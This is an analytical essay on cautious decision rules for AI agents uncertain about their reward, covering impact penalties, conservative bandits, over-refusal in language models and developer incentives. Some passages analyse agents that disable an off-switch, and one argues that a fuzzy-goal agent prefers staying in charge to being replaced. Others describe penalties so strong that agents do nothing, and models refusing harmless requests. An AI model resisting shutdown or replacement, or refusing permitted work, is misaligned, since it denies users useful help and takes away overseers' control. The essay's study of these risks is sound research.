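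In 1951 Savage proposed using regret in place of the losses in Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions. D's regret lies between 0 and 0.2, because its best option is only 0.2 better than its worst. Using regret also removes the dispute over the other zeros, since adding a constant to a candidate's values changes its best value by the same amount, so its regret stays the same.

Using regret as the neutral point, though, gives the most influence to the candidate with the most to gain. In the running example, it raises A's zero by 30 and B's by 20, so at β = 1 C's weight is less than one in ten trillion. The agent picks the mood drugs at every temperature, not only under the hard minimum.

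The effort example goes wrong in the same way. An effort of x earns x under the proxy and x − x²/2 under the true reward. Suppose the agent can't exceed an effort of M. Its regret is M − x under the proxy and (x − 1)²/2 under the true reward, and the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = √(2M − 1). With M = 100, the agent chooses an effort of 14.1 and gets a true reward of about −85. The averaging agent, with 90% of its weight on the proxy, chose 10 and got −40. A more capable agent has a higher M, so it does more damage under this rule.

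Chernoff's objection to regret, that unchosen options can affect the choice, matters here too. If the agent also has a fourth option of abolishing every institution that makes decisions for people, worth −50 under A, −50 under B and 40 under C, the largest regrets become 40 for doing nothing, 40.5 for the modest option, 50 for the extreme one and 80 for the new one. The agent would have drugged the population, but now does nothing because of an option it rejects. Manski's defence, that such switches matter only if they make people worse off, is harder to accept when the switch is this large and the agent can think up new options for itself.

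### Penalties for changing the world

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing side effects also have to choose a neutral point, which they call a baseline. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent has one main reward function and a set of auxiliary ones. For each auxiliary function, it estimates the total reward it could still collect by pursuing that function after taking an action a, written Qᵢ(a), and after doing nothing, written Qᵢ(∅). The agent then maximizes

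R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅),

where R is the main reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase changes what the agent could achieve under every function that involves vases, so it incurs a penalty even if R ignores vases.

Turner and colleagues used random auxiliary functions and did not assume that the true reward was among them. They argue that an action that destroys options for many random goals will usually destroy options for the intended one too. In one of their small simulated worlds, five random functions were enough.

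"Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" considers three baselines. The starting state baseline penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and it gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, which avoids further penalties. The *stepwise* inaction baseline compares acting with not acting at each step, so the robot is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to reverse it.

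The table shows how versions of AUP performed on five tests, with λ = 0.67 and 30 auxiliary functions. A plain agent has no penalty.

| Version | Doesn't wedge a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't undo a rescue | Doesn't block a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
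| Inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, penalizing only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

AUP penalizes gains as well as losses because of cases like the last row. An agent about to be shut down can expect no further reward, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve under nearly every function. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful changes, so it loses this protection.

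Even the full penalty must account for later steps. If shutdown is two steps away, comparing single steps gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch, although the loss of control is worth 250 at the discount factor Turner and colleagues used. The version that passed all five tests compared the consequences over nine steps.

Penalizing gains biases the agent towards the status quo if the auxiliary functions are things people care about. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the main reward in the running example is the average of A, B and C, and the penalty is λ times the average size of the change under each. The illustration is rough because AUP would measure the ability to pursue A, B and C, not their values. The agent picks the drugs when λ is below 0.65, the parties when it is between 0.65 and 0.82, and nothing above that. The useful middle range is far narrower than the soft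 minimum's. An option worth 1 under all three candidates scores 1 − λ, so when λ is above 1 the agent refuses an improvement on which all the candidates agree. The soft minimum scores that option at 1 at any temperature.

Turner and colleagues' agent stops at the same value of λ for a related reason. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing under any auxiliary function. The scaled penalty is then λ, so the net reward is 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing its task, and above 1 it never finishes. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of these methods, also says that too strong a penalty produces an agent that does nothing, and suggests starting with a strict penalty and then loosening it.

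### What the SafeLife tests measured

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward by creating or removing certain cells, and along the way it can disturb fragile green patterns that its reward function ignores. They trained a network to compress the game's images into one number and used it as AUP's only auxiliary function. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard training method, without a penalty.

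| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with cells that appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

During training the researchers raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. They explain that if the penalty for side effects grows too large too quickly, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by doing nothing.

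A cruder agent, penalized for every cell that differed from its initial value, caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the three tasks without random cells and about as many on the third, but it earned less reward on all three. When cells appeared at random, it usually earned nothing and wandered about. This shows a bias towards the status quo, since the agent was penalized for changes that happened by themselves. AUP gave up less reward, probably because its penalty is small for moving a crate that the agent can put back.

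However, the way the researchers scored side effects makes all these agents look better. They compared the green cells at the end of the game with how the cells would have been if the agent had never interfered. This assumes that people want the existing patterns to develop undisturbed. The assumption is reasonable for a test of side effects, but because of it SafeLife can't detect when an agent conserves too much.

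### The surgeon who keeps patients in pain

In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, Armstrong calls penalties of this kind too "syntactic", because they encode staying near a baseline but not which changes are good. He compares a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer with one carrying a vase to its destruction. The agent should leave the sushi alone and save the vase. No rule about distance from a baseline separates the two cases, but they are easy to separate for anyone who knows that people eat the sushi they order and rarely want their vases smashed. Armstrong proposes that the agent learn this from what typically happens in similar situations.

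A list of candidate reward functions has an advantage here, since the candidates reflect possible human preferences about sushi and vases and random auxiliary functions don't. But learning from what typically happens can add a preference for the status quo to the list. Armstrong mentions an AI super-surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. Patients who recovered well from past operations were also in pain for a while, so an AI that tries to preserve the features of successful operations would try to preserve the pain too.

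Suppose patients usually suffer 4 points of pain, and the AI can operate without causing any. Let d be the number of points by which it reduces the usual pain. One candidate reward function rewards comfort and gives a score of d, while the other rewards resemblance to past patients and gives −d. With the usual operation as the neutral point, the hard minimum is highest at d = 0, so the AI operates painlessly and then inflicts the usual 4 points of pain.

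If the resemblance candidate has weight q, the soft minimum is highest at

d = ln((1 − q)/q) / (2β),

or at the limit of 4 if the formula gives more. With q = 10% and β = 1, d is 1.1, and the patient still suffers 2.9 points of pain. The surgeon leaves the patient alone only if β is below about 0.27. With q = 1% the threshold rises to about 0.57.

This surgeon isn't idle, since restoring the old level of pain requires an extra injury. If the designer instead sets the zero of both reward functions at the outcome where the surgeon does nothing further after the operation, inflicting p points of pain scores −p for comfort and p for resemblance. The weighted average is negative whenever q is below a half, and the soft minimum is never higher than the average, so in that case the surgeon doesn't hurt anyone at any temperature.

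The inaction zero is less helpful in the middle of the operation. Doing nothing then leaves the patient open on the table, and under the hard minimum a tiny loss under any candidate would stop the surgeon from closing the wound. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out more generally that neither the inaction baseline nor its stepwise version is always a safe policy. It adds that both can encourage inaction in environments with nonlinear dynamics, where effects are out of proportion to their causes. A designer could instead use a safe way of finishing as the baseline, but she would have to know one for every task.

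### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have debated the same issue in public policy. A strong precautionary principle requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids everything, including inaction. For example, banning nuclear power may lead to more coal being burned, and long drug trials protect people from side effects while others die waiting for the drug.

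Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at some risks and neglect others. One reason he gives is loss aversion, since people measure losses from the status quo and pay less attention to gains they never receive. Another is a belief that nature is benign.

In the recession example, a rule against letting any candidate's reward fall below today's level rules out doing nothing (−5 under A), the parties (−2 under A and B) and the drugs (−10 under C). If zero is instead set at the result of inaction, the same rule permits only inaction, because the losses from inaction no longer count as losses. The minimum rule always ranks one option at least as high as the rest, so it avoids Sunstein's paralysis, but it is still open to his charge of selective attention.

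In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied by limiting the principle to cases that meet three conditions, which John Rawls had used to defend maximin reasoning in his theory of justice. The people deciding must have little reliable information about probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that policy isn't based on merely imaginable disasters.

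The case of the drugs could meet Gardiner's conditions if C is a realistic account of what people value. The case of the parties fails the third condition, because a little pestering is acceptable. A hospital AI that refuses to treat anyone fails the second, because its patients care a great deal about gains above the minimum. If applied to a list of candidates, the conditions would limit the veto to large losses under credible candidates. The soft minimum does roughly the same through its loss allowance.

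Under these conditions, though, maximin may rarely lead to a different choice than averaging. If gains above the guaranteed minimum counted for nothing, the cautious option would be at least as good as the others in every situation, so averaging would favor it too. The two methods differ only when people care somewhat about those gains but distrust the probabilities enough to give them up.

### Caution that doesn't depend on the zero

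Where the zeros are doesn't affect which action has the highest plain average, so the average can be used to test whether the candidates' values justify caution. If an agent that maximises the average would also hold back, the position of the zeros can't be the reason.

Suppose the drugs are permanent, but if the agent waits a year, people will settle which candidate is right. Waiting reduces the benefits by a tenth. Starting the drugs now is worth 30 if A is right, 20 if B is right and −10 if C is right. Waiting and then doing whatever the true candidate favours is worth 27 if A is right, 18 if B is right and 0 if C is right, since under C the agent would leave people alone.

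| Plan | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, permanent | 30 | 20 | −10 | 13.3 |
| Start now, can stop after a year | 30 | 20 | −1 | 16.3 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 27 | 18 | 0 | 15.0 |

An averaging agent waits if the drugs are permanent and starts at once if it can reverse them after losing only 1 under C. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in 1974, and economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Waiting has this benefit only if the agent can learn more about which candidate is right in the meantime. Otherwise, it only delays the same decision.

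The soft minimum can also favour action. If waiting lost more than a fifth of the benefits, the average for waiting would fall below 13.3 and the agent would start at once. Untreated patients can die and species can disappear while the agent deliberates. These losses are irreversible too, and an agent that treats inaction as the safe default will overlook them.

AUP is closer to this kind of caution than its penalty on all change suggests. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can travel between two states in at most k steps each way, the states differ in attainable reward by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.97, the limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo and 8.8 for one that takes ten, while a permanent change can alter attainable reward by up to 33. Their aim is to let designers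 correct a wrong reward function later, so the option value belongs to the designers.

Present conditions can also be evidence about the candidates. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, in which an agent that finds an unbroken vase in a room infers that people must have taken care to avoid it. This gives the agent a reason to protect the vase, but the reason belongs in the weights on the candidates, which the agent should update if people say they hate the vase. A neutral point set at today's state would keep the vase in the baseline for comparison whatever people said.

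In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong describes a version of starting strict and then loosening in which the AI learns which human values are fragile and replaces its general caution with caution suited to each. He also thinks extra caution may be needed when the AI's own choices break a pattern that used to hold, such as when an AI that enforces the law becomes powerful enough to change it. That would be a reason to treat changes the agent makes differently from changes that happen anyway. It supports setting the zero at the result of inaction for some decisions, but not when the agent could soften a recession by holding a few parties.

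## How cautious agents fare against less cautious ones

Even with well-chosen zeros, an agent that hedges or holds back usually gets less reward than it could have. One way to measure this loss is to compare the agent with an informed agent, which knows the right candidate and maximizes it. The cautious agent can at best tie with the informed one, so this loss is never negative. Another way is to compare the agent with a rival that picks a proxy and maximizes that. This loss is negative when the proxy is wrong and the rival does damage.

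### The cost in the running example

The informed agent picks the mood drugs if A or B is right and does nothing if C is right. A rival that maximizes A or B always picks the drugs. The table shows how much less true value the soft-minimum agent gets than each of them, with equal weights and one option to pick. Each group of three numbers gives the shortfall if A, B or C is right, in that order.

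| β | Choice | Loss to the informed agent | Loss to the proxy maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Extreme | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | Modest | 27, 18, 0.5 | 27, 18, −9.5 |
| 3 | Nothing | 30, 20, 0 | 30, 20, −10 |

At β = 0.05 the agent makes the same choice as the rival, so the two do equally well, and both are mistaken if C is right. At β = 1 the agent gives up nine-tenths of the available value if A or B is right, and avoids nearly all the damage if C is right. When β rises from 1 to 3, it loses another 3 points if A is right or 2 if B is right, and avoids another half a point of damage if C is right.

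Averaged over the three cases with the designer's own weights, the agent scores 11.8 less than the rival at β = 1 and 13.3 less at β = 3. Caution would be the better choice if she gave C much more weight, or if the drugs were worse. If the drugs scored −100 under C instead of −10, the parties would have the higher average score once C had more than 18% of the weight.

The designer can calculate an upper limit on how much weighted-average reward the cautious agent loses compared with the averaging agent. The cautious agent chooses the option with the highest soft-minimum score, and no option's score exceeds its weighted average. So the loss is at most the weighted average of the averaging agent's choice minus that choice's score. At β = 0.1, the averaging agent chooses the drugs, which have an average of 13.33 and a score of 0.33, so the limit is 13.0. The actual loss is 11.8.

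These comparisons assume that each agent acts on its own population. If both act in the same town and the rival puts everyone on mood drugs, the cautious agent's restraint protects nobody. It could try to stop the rival, but whether it does depends on where zero is set. If zero is set at the result of inaction, which now includes the drugs, blocking the rival is worth −30 under A, −20 under B and 10 under C. The average is −13.3 and the soft minimum is never higher than the average, so the agent doesn't interfere at any temperature. If zero is set at today's state, blocking the rival scores 0 and not blocking it scores −8.9 at β = 1, so the agent blocks it.

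### Dai's objection

In 2019 Wei Dai asked Armstrong whether an AI with a deliberately fuzzy goal would ever settle on what the goal was. If not, Dai expected it to lose an astronomical amount of potential value, because it would keep using resources on values that people might have but don't. Armstrong replied that the fuzziness would never fully go away. His approach was meant to prevent disasters from optimizing the wrong thing, and he was working on other ways to arrive at people's actual values.

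Dai answered that permanent waste on that scale could itself be an existential catastrophe, unless people could shut the AI down before it used up much of the universe's resources. That would require the AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. But then, Dai argued, the AI's safety would come mostly from its corrigibility.

Armstrong argued for accepting the loss because he thinks human values have diminishing returns to resources, so a share of the universe may be worth nearly as much as all of it. He added that even without diminishing returns, the loss could be worth accepting if maximizing the best current guess would probably end badly.

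The objection is stronger for the soft minimum than Dai's wording suggests. Suppose the agent divides R units of resources between two candidates, and each gives one point per unit it receives. The soft minimum is highest when the two shares differ by ln(p₁/p₂)/β. With weights of 99% and 1% and β = 1, the difference is 4.6 units. If R is 100, the unlikely candidate gets 47.7 units. If R is a million, it gets about two units less than half. With a fixed β, the weights therefore have less and less effect on the split as the agent gains resources. The designer can prevent this by making β inversely proportional to R, but she then also accepts larger losses.

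### Testing the two answers

The benefit of diminishing returns depends on how fast they diminish. The table shows how much of the true candidate's best attainable value the agent obtains if it divides 10²⁰ units equally among all the candidates.

| Value of r units | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| √r | 71% | 32% | 3.2% |
| ln(1 + r) | 98.5% | 95% | 85% |

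Hedging loses little value even across a thousand candidates if returns are logarithmic, but it loses nearly all the value if they follow a square root, even though those returns also diminish. Armstrong's first answer therefore works only if human values level off quickly, and it is weaker for an agent that keeps a long list of candidates.

Diminishing returns also make the soft minimum less necessary, since an averaging agent then hedges on its own. With logarithmic returns, the averaging agent gives a candidate with a weight of 1% about 10¹⁸ units, which yields 90% of that candidate's maximum reward. The soft minimum still offers extra protection when one candidate's gain damages another, as with the mood drugs, because sharing resources doesn't help in that case.

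For the second answer, suppose the cautious agent secures a share s of the best attainable value whatever the truth is. The rival gets all of it if its proxy is right. If the proxy is wrong, which has a probability q, the rival destroys d times that value. Caution does better on average when

q > (1 − s)/(1 + d).

If a cautious agent always secures half the available value, and a less cautious rival secures all of it when its proxy is right and nothing when it is wrong, the cautious agent does better on average only when the proxy is wrong more than half the time. If the cautious agent secures only a tenth of the value, the proxy has to be wrong more than 90% of the time. But if the rival's mistake destroys nine times the available value, and the cautious agent secures half, the cautious agent does better once the proxy is wrong more than 5% of the time.

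Armstrong's answer is sound when disasters are likely or very large. But a designer who knows that they are can include them in the candidate reward functions and average the candidates, which is the argument Armstrong made against the hard minimum. The remaining reason to use the soft minimum is that she may have underestimated how likely or how large the disasters are.

Corrigibility would reduce the waste from hedging. If hedging wastes half of what the agent uses, and people replace the agent after it has used a tenth of the resources, they lose 5% of the total. But Dai feared that a hedging AI wouldn't help people resolve their own uncertainty and would obstruct them, because once they resolved it, their values would differ from the AI's and they would want to shut it down.

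Whether a soft-minimum agent accepts replacement by a less cautious agent depends on what its candidate reward functions represent. Suppose it has 100 units to divide between two equally weighted candidates, with β = 1, and people propose to replace it with an agent that maximizes whichever candidate they decide is right. If the agent treats the candidates as guesses about what people want, and expects people to find the answer, each candidate gets 100 in the case where it is right. The replacement then has a soft minimum of 100, compared with 50 for an even split, so the agent prefers to be replaced. If the candidates are permanent parts of a fuzzy goal, the replacement gives 100 to one and 0 to the other. Its soft minimum is then 0.69, well below the 50 from an even split, so the agent prefers to stay in charge.

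Armstrong's description fits the second case. He told Dai that the fuzziness would remain even if the AI knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains, because the AI has to draw boundaries between concepts that people haven't drawn themselves. He also said the proposal was closer to a design for low-impact agents and was not one for corrigible agents. He expected people to choose between the approaches and to accept a known loss only after an approach had gone as far as it could.

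### Staying close to a baseline

Caution can lose an agent much less reward if the agent learns from the results of its choices. Researchers have worked this out for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always picking the best option.

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary company, Zonlex, that wants to try new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. In general, the agent's total reward must stay above 1 − α times what the existing policy would have earned, at every step. Zonlex has α = 0.1, and a smaller α means a stricter limit.

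Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a budget. Suppose the existing design earns 0.5 per visitor and α is 0.1, so the agent must average at least 0.45. Showing a visitor the existing design adds 0.05 to the budget. Showing one a design that earns 0.4 uses up 0.05, and a design that earns nothing uses up 0.45. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It estimates a range for what each design earns and picks the design whose range has the highest upper end. (This is the standard UCB method, short for upper confidence bound.)
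2. It calculates a cautious estimate of the budget if it used that design.
3. If the estimate is at least 0, it uses the design. Otherwise it falls back on the existing one and builds up the budget.

With K new designs and n visitors, the regret of ordinary UCB grows roughly as √(Kn). Wu and colleagues prove that the limit adds regret proportional to K/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is what the existing design earns. Both expressions omit slowly growing logarithmic factors. Halving α doubles the added regret, but this added regret per visitor shrinks towards zero as n grows. A simpler method, which uses the existing design until it has saved enough to cover all later exploration, instead multiplies the whole regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example.

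They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid added regret on the order of K/(αμ₀), even if the limit applies only at the end. When an adversary chooses the rewards, their algorithm's added regret grows with the square of 1/(αμ₀), and they don't know whether a better method could avoid this.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to choices that depend on circumstances, such as who is visiting the site, with rewards that are a linear function of those circumstances. Its algorithm falls back on the existing policy only a finite number of times, so the regret from caution doesn't grow with time, and it is smaller the closer the existing policy is to the best one. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) drops the linear assumption and uses neural networks to predict losses. Its agent's total loss may never exceed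 1 + α times the existing policy's, and the added regret is again roughly K/α.

Two features of these problems limit how far their results apply to candidate reward functions. In a bandit problem the agent sees the true reward after each choice, so it can stop being cautious about an option once it has enough evidence. Deb and colleagues also assume that the true cost function is among those their method considers. An agent with candidate reward functions may never see the true reward, in which case it keeps losing reward through caution. If A is right, the agent at β = 1 loses 27 on each decision, or 2,700 over a hundred.

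The baselines also differ. The budget grows because the existing policy earns reward, and the added loss rises without limit as μ₀ approaches zero. Inaction is scored at 0, so it adds nothing to the budget. If new options could also lose value, an agent that started with no budget and had only inaction to fall back on could never try one that might turn out badly. A hospital AI can build a budget by continuing the current treatments while it learns, but not by doing nothing.

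### Investors who lose their wealth

Economists have long argued that markets select for accurate beliefs, since investors who misjudge the odds gradually lose money to those who don't. Several papers examine how cautious investors fare in such a market. In these papers, an investor vanishes if her consumption shrinks towards zero and survives otherwise.

*Living with ambiguity* (Condie 2008) studies investors who judge every plan by their worst prior, like the investor in the example who stays out of the market. Its main theorem is that such an investor almost surely vanishes under three conditions. The economy as a whole must face risk, so that total wealth differs between good and bad years. Another investor must maximize expected utility with correct beliefs. The cautious investor must satisfy what Condie calls the strict minimum consensus property, which roughly means that her priors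 always include some on every side of the truth.

da Silva (2015), in *Survival and Uncertainty through Variational Preferences*, works through an example. Good and bad years are equally likely, and the economy produces 1 unit in a bad year and 1 + δ in a good one. An accurate investor trades with one who thinks that the probability of a bad year is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. Both have logarithmic utility.

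Suppose δ is 0.5. The cautious investor insures herself heavily against bad years, acting as if their probability were at least 0.6. At 0.6, each bad year multiplies her consumption relative to the accurate investor's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each good year multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, so after 50 good and 50 bad years her relative consumption is at most 13% of what it was. She lost out because she acted on a different model from the true one, which was on her list the whole time.

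The soft minimum is less extreme, and Guerdijkova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, cover it without using the name. They study the smooth ambiguity model. If its curved function φ(y) is −exp(−βy), which they call constant absolute ambiguity aversion, the investor follows the soft minimum. Such an investor vanishes with positive probability, and in expectation, if these conditions hold:

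- The economy as a whole faces risk.
- Nature draws a new set of probabilities every period, so nobody can learn which one comes next.
- The other investor maximizes expected utility, and the two have the same utility function, discount factor, endowments and correct beliefs about how often each set of probabilities occurs.
- The cautious investor's own endowment leaves her exposed to the doubt about probabilities in every period.

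If the probabilities are drawn only once, both investors learn them and the cautious one survives. She also survives if total wealth is the same in every year, because she can insure herself completely. In both cases she ends up acting like an ordinary investor and has no lasting effect on prices.

The reason for the soft minimum's failure is visible in its formula. The cautious investor acts like an ordinary investor with two changes. She uses the effective weights instead of the true ones, which loses her money. She also multiplies her discount factor by

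Σ pᵢ φ′(xᵢ) / φ′(score),

where xᵢ is her expected future value under the i-th set of probabilities. A factor above 1 makes her save more, which can offset the losses. For the soft minimum, φ′(x) is β exp(−βx), and exp(−β × score) equals Σ pᵢ exp(−βxᵢ) by definition. The factor is therefore exactly 1 at every temperature, and nothing offsets the wrong weights.

The log mix, φ(x) = ln x, does better. Its factor is the geometric mean of the xᵢ times the average of 1/xᵢ. For two equally likely values of 1 and 4, this is 2 × 0.625 = 1.25, so the investor counts the future a quarter more heavily and saves more. Guerdijkova and Sciubba prove that an investor with a logarithmic or power function survives with positive probability and in expectation.

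Guerdijkova and Sciubba's *Survival with ambiguity* (2014), the published version, gives a more general test for an economy with large, lasting ambiguity. It compares the investor's ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, with her prudence, −φ‴/φ″, which measures how strongly doubt makes her save. Investors whose aversion falls as they become better off survive if their prudence is more than twice their aversion. If the economy also faces overall risk, they drive the accurate investors out of the market. For the soft minimum, both quantities equal β, so it fails the test at every temperature, and such investors survive only where there is no overall risk. For the log mix, prudence is exactly twice aversion, which is right at the threshold. For φ(x) = √x, prudence is three times aversion, which is above it.

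Da Silva reaches a different conclusion for multiplier preferences, which use the same formula as the soft minimum. His investor faces one penalty for divergence over her whole plan, and she survives if and only if her reference model never gives zero probability to something that truly can happen, over the whole infinite future. (He also requires her utility at zero consumption to be finite.) The results differ because, in da Silva's version, the opponent's penalty for changing the probabilities grows in proportion to 1/δ^t, where δ is the discount factor. With a yearly discount factor of 0.96, the penalty is 7.7 times as high after 50 years, so the investor gradually becomes less cautious. Guerdijkova and Sciubba's investor uses the same β in every period, so her caution does not fade in this way.

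None of these papers deals with uncertainty about goals. Markets reward agents that predict accurately and save, and an agent that wants only videos of happy people can do both. Uncertainty about reward functions also need not make an agent a bad investor. If A, B and C all value money equally, a gamble on shares has the same expected value under each, so it carries no penalty and the agent invests like anyone else.

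The cautious agent would fall behind if some candidate reward function penalized profitable ways of earning money, such as pestering customers. Suppose this limits it to a return of 4% a year while its rival earns 5%. If both start with the same amount, after a century the cautious agent has 38% as much as its rival. Over a long time, even a small restriction on how an agent earns money can leave most resources with agents that aren't restricted.

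### Refusals in language models

Refusing a request is a language model's nearest equivalent to inaction. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. It visibly inconveniences users, and a developer can reduce it by making the model more permissive, but the model may then also comply with harmful requests.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *OR-Bench* (2025), using about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and a smaller set of toxic prompts. They tested 32 models from eight families. Models that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

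These models do not use the soft minimum, so the results can't show how often an agent would do nothing at a given β. The results also compare models that differ in many ways besides caution, and most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the refusal rates may be out of date. A better test would run one agent at several temperatures and count both the harmless tasks it declined and the harmful ones it carried out. Refusing also isn't neutral under every candidate reward function, because someone who asks about the symptoms of an overdose may be harmed if the model doesn't answer.

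### The developer's incentives

Developers have a commercial reason to raise the temperature. In the running example, if the designer's equal weights are right, the rival's users end up ten times as well off as the cautious agent's two times out of three (30 against 3, or 20 against 2). Customers will notice the difference. The damage under C is rarer and may fall on people who didn't choose the product.

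Liability gives developers a reason to prefer cautious agents. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a Rethink Priorities report partly funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) point out that agents with reckless attitudes to risk can expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability.

If a developer earns a fixed share of its users' gains and pays the same share of any losses, the drugs are still more profitable on average than the parties. Liability would have to count each point of harm about 4.7 times before the parties became more profitable. The multiple would have to be higher still if the developer could escape some claims because victims can't prove what caused the harm or because the company has gone bankrupt.

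Clatterbuck and colleagues also ask who should set an agent's attitude to risk. If the agent is a proxy for its user, it should copy the user's attitude. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, the developer should set or limit the attitude. They cite strong evidence that most people are somewhat averse to risk in most situations, so many users might choose a fairly cautious agent for themselves. But a user who is sure A is right would choose a β near 0, and the people who end up on mood drugs would have no say. This is a reason for a limit the user can't change.

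A developer that sets such a limit may still abandon it if competitors don't have one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

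The policy governs a company's decisions and has no temperature, but it is under similar pressure. The argument for the new condition is reasonable, and it is the same as in the town with two agents. A developer that stops while a rival carries on bears all the disadvantages of stopping and may prevent little of the harm. But if every developer adopted the condition, only one with a clear lead would ever have to pause, so nobody would have to pause in a close race.
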